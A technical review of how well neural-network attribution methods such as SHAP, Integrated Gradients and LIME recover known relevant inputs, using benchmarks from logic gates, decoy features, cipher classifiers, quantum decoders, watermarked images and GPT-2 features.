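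If the system in use averages the copies' raw output scores, an average of their attributions can describe it exactly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear, so with the same background or baseline, the combined network's attribution for a bit in one sample is the average of the copies' attributions. These attributions must keep their signs until they are averaged. If a bit adds 1 to the output of one copy and subtracts 1 from the output of another, the two effects cancel in the combined network, but an average of absolute attributions does not show this. DASH takes absolute values before averaging over the copies, so its ranking describes the separate copies and not their combination.

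When only one copy of a network is in use, its own scores are the ones that describe it. Caraker and colleagues recommend that someone debugging such a network report those scores next to the DASH average, with a warning about the pairs of features whose order is unstable.

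## Do the rankings find the bits that are known to matter?

Attribution methods can agree and still all be wrong, because they can share an error. Known-answer tests give stronger evidence, since they use tasks where the features that matter are already known. Koenen and Wright ran such tests in simulations where the features acted separately. Other tests include interactions between features, and a few use real bits from ciphers and quantum error correction.

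### Logic gates with irrelevant inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) ran the most direct test for bits in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, using small tasks built from logic gates. In the simplest version, a network reads eight inputs, each −1 or +1. Two feed an AND gate, two feed an OR gate, two feed an XOR gate, and the last two affect nothing. A final AND, OR or XOR gate, depending on the task, combines the three results. XOR here means that exactly one input is 1. One harder version has three inputs per gate, and another has inputs with four possible values.

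They trained convolutional networks and transformers on these tasks and applied 12 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, KernelSHAP and feature permutation. Feature permutation shuffles a feature's values among samples and records how the output changes. The experiments used 33,600 trained networks, including those retrained for a check described below. The main results come from 233 original networks that classified every test sample correctly.

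For each sample, Schwenke and Atzmueller look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer. If the final gate is OR, a single 1 at the OR gate that feeds it guarantees an output of 1. Guaranteeing an output of 0 takes five inputs: one 0 at the AND gate and both inputs of the other two gates. No input in the smallest set should score below an irrelevant one. If several sets tie for smallest, any of them is a valid explanation.

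No method passed. In many samples, an irrelevant input outscored a needed one.

They also averaged the scores over samples and compared the averages with the feature importances of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on the same task. The forest gave the irrelevant inputs very little importance, but many attribution methods gave them quite high average scores. Only the averages from Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and feature permutation resembled the forest's importances, and only feature permutation ranked the gates consistently.

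The forest is a questionable standard, though. It is a different model, and it was slightly less accurate than the networks, especially when the final gate was XOR. For tasks this small, the average flip sizes follow directly from the truth table. With eight binary inputs, they are:

| Final gate | Each AND input | Each OR input | Each XOR input | Each irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0 |
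| OR | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| XOR | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0 |

The forest always gave the top rank to the gate of the same type as the final gate. When the final gate is AND or OR, the XOR inputs tie with that same-type gate by average flip size. Forests tend to undervalue XOR inputs because splitting the data on one of them alone doesn't separate the classes, so a method whose averages differ from the forest's could still be right.

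### Is the smallest sufficient set a fair standard?

Some methods can fail this test while correctly measuring something else. Suppose the final gate is OR and both its inputs are 1. Either input is enough to guarantee the answer, so passing the test requires at least one of them to score well. But flipping either one alone doesn't change the answer, so occlusion with the opposite value as the baseline correctly gives both a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant input. Any small disturbance can then rank the irrelevant input above them.

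The network may also use a sufficient set that isn't the smallest. If both AND inputs are 1 and only one OR input is 1, either the AND pair or the single OR input guarantees an output of 1, but only the OR input counts as the smallest set. A network's raw score might depend mostly on the AND gate in such samples, and a method that correctly reported this could fail the test.

Also, a network with perfect accuracy can still respond to the irrelevant inputs, as long as they never change the predicted class. If flipping an irrelevant input moves the raw score from 6 to 5, the class stays the same, but a nonzero attribution for that input is correct. Flipping the irrelevant inputs and recording the raw score would show how often this happens.

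The test therefore shows that the order of the scores in one sample does not reliably identify the inputs that guarantee the answer. It is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the networks. The high average scores for irrelevant inputs are more worrying, because a method that satisfies the dummy axiom gives 0 to any input that the network ignores. Either the networks responded to those inputs or some of the methods wrongly gave them nonzero scores.

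### Decoy features

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, hid a few informative features among up to 2,046 random ones, called decoys. The features are continuous, but one task is a continuous form of XOR. In another, the positive samples lie on a ring in the plane of two features. Two more tasks combine these patterns, and one of them adds a noisy sum of two other features.

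Each dataset had 1,000 samples. Passemiers and colleagues trained small networks, ranked the features by mean absolute score on held-out samples, and checked what share of the p informative features appeared in the top p. The table gives this share, averaged over all numbers of decoys. The last column gives the share expected from a random ranking, which is well above 0 because the average includes the easy cases with few or no decoys.

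| Task | Informative features | Ten attribution methods | Random forest | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 23.5–26.5% | 100% | 18.2% |
| XOR | 2 | 52.3–54.5% | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| Ring or XOR | 4 | 32.9–36.2% | 88.8% | 20.0% |
| Ring, XOR or sum | 6 | 55.3–56.4% | 85.3% | 25.0% |

The ten methods include saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, feature ablation and sampled Shapley values. They performed almost identically on these four tasks, and on the ring task they did little better than a random ranking.

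The poor rankings may be partly due to the networks themselves. On the ring task, their predictions were close to random guessing once there were more than 32 features. A network that has learned from accidental patterns in the decoys relies on those decoys, so an accurate attribution method should rank them highly. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The Shapley results support this explanation. Shapley values computed on the random forest, which had learned the ring, identified both informative features at every number of decoys, but those computed on the networks identified only 23.5% of the informative features on average. The benchmark is good evidence against using a poorly trained network to discover which features matter, but it provides little evidence about which attribution method is best.

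### A cipher classifier that compares bits

With a real cipher, nobody chooses the informative bits in advance, but researchers can sometimes work out afterwards exactly what a network learned. Zhang, Yao and colleagues did this in *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) for a classifier with 256 input bits. Each input summarizes a set of ciphertexts. In half of the samples, the set comes from specially structured plaintexts, and in the other half, random values replace the structure.

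The classifier recognized 100% of the structured samples and 99.6% of the random ones. It mistook about 0.4% of the random samples, or 1 in 256, for structured ones. Since 256 is 2⁸, this is the rate expected if the classifier checked eight independent yes-or-no conditions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the feature it had learned involved only 8 bits.

They then ran a bit sensitivity test, which replaces one input bit at a time with a random value and measures the drop in accuracy. It flagged 16 bits, twice the expected eight. These bits formed eight pairs, and the two bits in each pair were always equal in structured samples. The classifier was checking these eight equalities, so eight was the correct number of conditions and 16 was the correct number of input bits.

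To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues trained a new network on the 16 bits alone. With so few inputs, they could run it on all 65,536 possible strings and convert the results into a Boolean formula. The simplified formula was true exactly when the two bits in each of the eight pairs were equal. The formula describes the new network, but it also explains the original network's error rate and why it was sensitive to those 16 bits.

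These bits are equal in structured samples, but the network needs both because the signal is whether they match. They are therefore not redundant like the bits a and b in the first section, where the network could use either bit and ignore the other.

Some attribution methods would fail on this formula. Flipping any one of the 16 relevant bits in a structured sample would change the output from 1 to 0, but with zeros as the baseline, the exact Shapley value of every bit is 0. The all-zeros string also has eight matching pairs, so the formula outputs 1 for both the baseline and the sample, and the scores must add up to 0. The bits that equal 0 score 0, and the relevant bits that equal 1 are interchangeable, so they also score 0.

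### Attribution scores on another cipher

Two groups applied attribution methods to classifiers for simplified versions of the cipher SPECK. These classifiers read 64 bits from a pair of ciphertexts and predict whether the pair came from related plaintexts.

Băcuieți, Batina and Picek (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks Aiding Cryptanalysis*, applied LIME to a classifier with 91.5% accuracy on the easiest version. LIME gave every bit an insignificant score, and the scores varied from sample to sample. If the scores were right, removing any or all of the bits would hardly matter, which can't be true of an accurate classifier. Băcuieți and colleagues suspected that LIME's linear model was unsuitable and concluded that the task needs a stronger explanation method.

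The equality formula shows how a linear model can fail. Suppose LIME flips each bit of a structured sample with probability 1/2 and weights all the resulting strings equally. Whether or not it flips the first bit of a pair, the two bits match half the time. The average output is therefore the same in both cases, and the best linear model gives the bit a coefficient of 0. Giving more weight to strings close to the sample helps only if enough of the strings differ from it in very few bits.

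Benamira, Gerault and colleagues had more success in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*. They found that the first layer of a SPECK classifier mostly combined bits by comparing them, so they trained a classifier directly on such comparisons, making each input bit the XOR of two or four ciphertext bits. This turns an interaction between several bits into the effect of one, which is much easier for an attribution method to detect.

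They scored the 64 new bits with six methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, GradientSHAP, saliency, Shapley values and occlusion. They grouped the samples by the classifier's confidence and combined the scores in each group in three ways: the sum, the median and the mean of the absolute scores. The sum and the mean always give the same ranking, so only two of the three are effectively different. They kept the top 16 or 18 bits from each ranking.

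To check the selected groups of bits, they built a new classifier around them. For each group, a table records how likely a sample is to be real given the values of those bits, and an ensemble of decision trees combines the probabilities from about 150 groups. The new classifier was almost as accurate as the network and usually gave the same answer:

| Version of SPECK | Network's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy | Identical predictions |
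|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 92.9% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| 6 rounds | 78.8% | 77.9% | 93.1% |

This is good evidence that the groups contain most of the information the network used. Bits outside any one group may still matter, since the 50 most effective groups that Benamira and colleagues list cover 61 of the 64 bits. They chose those groups for their performance, so the result doesn't validate every ranking. They also don't say which attribution method or averaging rule produced the useful rankings. A comparison with random groups of 16 bits would show how much the attribution scores contributed.

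### Pairs of bits in quantum error correction

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they spread each unit of information over several quantum bits (qubits) and repeatedly measure whether the qubits are still consistent with each other. A decoder uses the resulting bits to predict whether the stored information has flipped. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) used DeepSHAP to find out what neural decoders had learned.

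One type of fault is especially dangerous because it spreads from a measurement qubit to two of the qubits that hold the information. Such a fault shows up in a specific pair of bits, one from an extra "flag" measurement and one from an ordinary error check. Bödeker and colleagues knew these pairs from the design of the circuit, so they knew which bits the decoder should combine.

The researchers calculated how strongly the scores of each pair of bits correlated over many samples. Among bits from the same round of measurements, three pairs stood out, each made up of a flag and an error check. These are the three pairs that signal dangerous faults. Averaging each bit's scores separately could not have shown which bits belong together.

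They then followed the correlations during training and checked the decoder's behavior directly by simulating every possible single fault in two rounds of measurements. At first the decoder always predicted that nothing had flipped, which was wrong for about 4% of the faults. By about the 30th pass through the training data, it handled every fault correctly. The correlations for the dangerous pairs diverged from those for other pairs at about the time this improvement began. The error rate also became proportional to the square of the physical error rate, as expected if only two or more faults together can cause a failure.

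Two bits' scores can correlate just because the bits themselves do. For the function a + b, each bit's SHAP value is the bit minus its average, so the two scores correlate exactly as strongly as the bits, even though a and b don't interact. A dangerous fault sets both bits of a pair at once, which would produce some correlation in any decoder that uses both. The changes during training are more convincing, because they reflect changes in the network rather than in the data.

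The same complication affects a second finding. Bödeker and colleagues trained a decoder with two outputs, one for each of the two kinds of flip that can affect the stored information. The scores for one output showed correlations between pairs of bits that are only relevant to the other. They took this to mean that the network was mixing up the two tasks, which would explain why it performed worse than separate networks. But a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so the effect on the output could be tiny. Flipping those pairs and recording the output they aren't relevant to would test the explanation directly.

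### Do scores follow conspicuous features?

A feature may get a high score because it stands out in the input, and not because it helps with the task. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of the pictures and trained networks on three versions of the data:

- The watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helps to tell them apart.

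- It appears on half of each, so it is uninformative.

- It never appears during training.

The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their score for how reliably they ranked dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative in the test pictures.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They measured the average absolute score in the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio. When they compared only the networks trained with an informative watermark and those trained with an uninformative one, the difference in training explained 2–3%. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use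 the network, also highlighted the watermark.

Part of the effect came from how the colors were coded. The watermark brightened the picture, and brighter pixels had larger values. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding and trained new networks, GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermarked area lower scores than before. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three training settings. This fits the earlier description of how coding affects the scores of bits.

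The study is strong evidence that a feature can score high without being useful for the task. It is less clear that the scores are wrong about what the networks rely on. Networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when watermarks appeared, at 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermarks did affect their outputs and deserved some credit. The networks trained on uninformative watermarks are a better test, because their performance barely changed. But Clark and colleagues point out that even these networks may have had to detect the watermark to correct for it. Measuring how much the watermark changed each network's output would help settle the question.

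### Features inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares attribution scores with the effects of changing features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of which are 0. A small classifier, or probe, learned to predict from these features whether a movie review was positive. The attribution methods explained the probe, while the interventions tested how changing features affected how strongly GPT-2 Small predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

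For a probe with one hidden layer, the scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. But SHAP scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects in the language model, and did not significantly predict their direction. So agreement between the methods was a poor guide to those effects. SHAP may still have described the probe accurately, because the probe can use a feature's information about a review even if that feature doesn't influence the language model's next word.

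The study also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. SHAP and the other methods were much better at finding features affected by an added sentiment clause than those affected by a deleted sentiment word. The chance that an affected feature scored higher than an unaffected one was 79% for additions and 52% for deletions, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is probably because deleting a word switches its features off, and a feature that is usually 0 scores close to 0 when it is off. Similarly, x1 in the example function F scores 2.7 when it is 1 but only −0.3 when it is 0.

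Averaging SHAP scores improved predictions of the size of the effects but not their direction. For the same probe, and counting only features that were active in the sentence, the correlation with size was 0.37 for averaged scores and 0.08 for the sentence's own scores. For direction, the correlations were −0.44 and 0.09, respectively. The cancellation described earlier, which brings the signed means of SHAP values close to 0, may partly explain the poor result for direction.

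### Checks when nobody knows the answer

For most networks, nobody knows the right ranking. People then check a ranking in one of three ways.

One way to test a ranking is to change the top-ranked bits and measure how much the output or the accuracy changes. This tests the network in question, and for a single bit it measures the flip effect directly. If several bits are changed at once, the result depends on the replacement values, and the new inputs may be unlike anything in the data. Changing the same number of randomly chosen bits gives a useful comparison.

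The second is to remove the top-ranked bits from the data and train a new network. If the accuracy falls, those bits contained information that the others couldn't replace. This avoids running a network on inputs unlike its training data, but it tests the data rather than the original network. The original network may have relied on a redundant bit that the new network can do without.

Retraining can also mislead if it removes different bits from each sample. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked the low-scoring inputs in each sample and trained new networks on the rest. The new networks were often more accurate than the visible inputs should have allowed, because the pattern of masks contained information about the answer. Suppose the answer is x1, and a method always masks x1 but masks x2 only when the answer is 0. The new network can then read the answer from whether x2 is visible. A global ranking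 avoids this problem because every sample loses the same bits, so the pattern of masks contains no information about the answer.

The third check, which Adebayo and colleagues popularized in 2018, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recalculates the scores. If the ranking stays the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. For example, gradient times input may keep favoring bits that are often 1, because the bit's value is part of the score. But passing this check proves little, because a method that ranked the bits at random would also produce a different ranking.

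The equality formula from the cipher classifier shows how much the first two checks can disagree. The next table assumes that half of the samples are structured and the other 240 bits contain no useful information.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Flip one of the 16 relevant bits | 49.8% |
| Replace one of them with a random bit | 74.8% |
| Flip both bits of one pair | 99.8% |
| Flip all 16 | 99.8% |
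| Replace all 16 with random bits | 50% |
| Set all 16 to 0 | 50% |
| Retrain without one of them | 99.6% |
| Retrain without one bit from each pair | 50% |

Flipping one bit breaks a pair, so the formula rejects every structured sample. Retraining without that bit barely reduces accuracy, because the other seven comparisons still reject 127 out of 128 random samples. Someone who used only the retraining check might conclude that the bit is unimportant, although the original classifier depends on it.

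Flipping all 16 bits has no effect, because every pair that matched before still matches. A perfect ranking would therefore appear worthless if the check flipped all the top-ranked bits together. Replacing the bits with random values does show that the group matters, because the formula then rejects almost every sample. Setting them to 0 also shows this, because the formula then accepts every sample.
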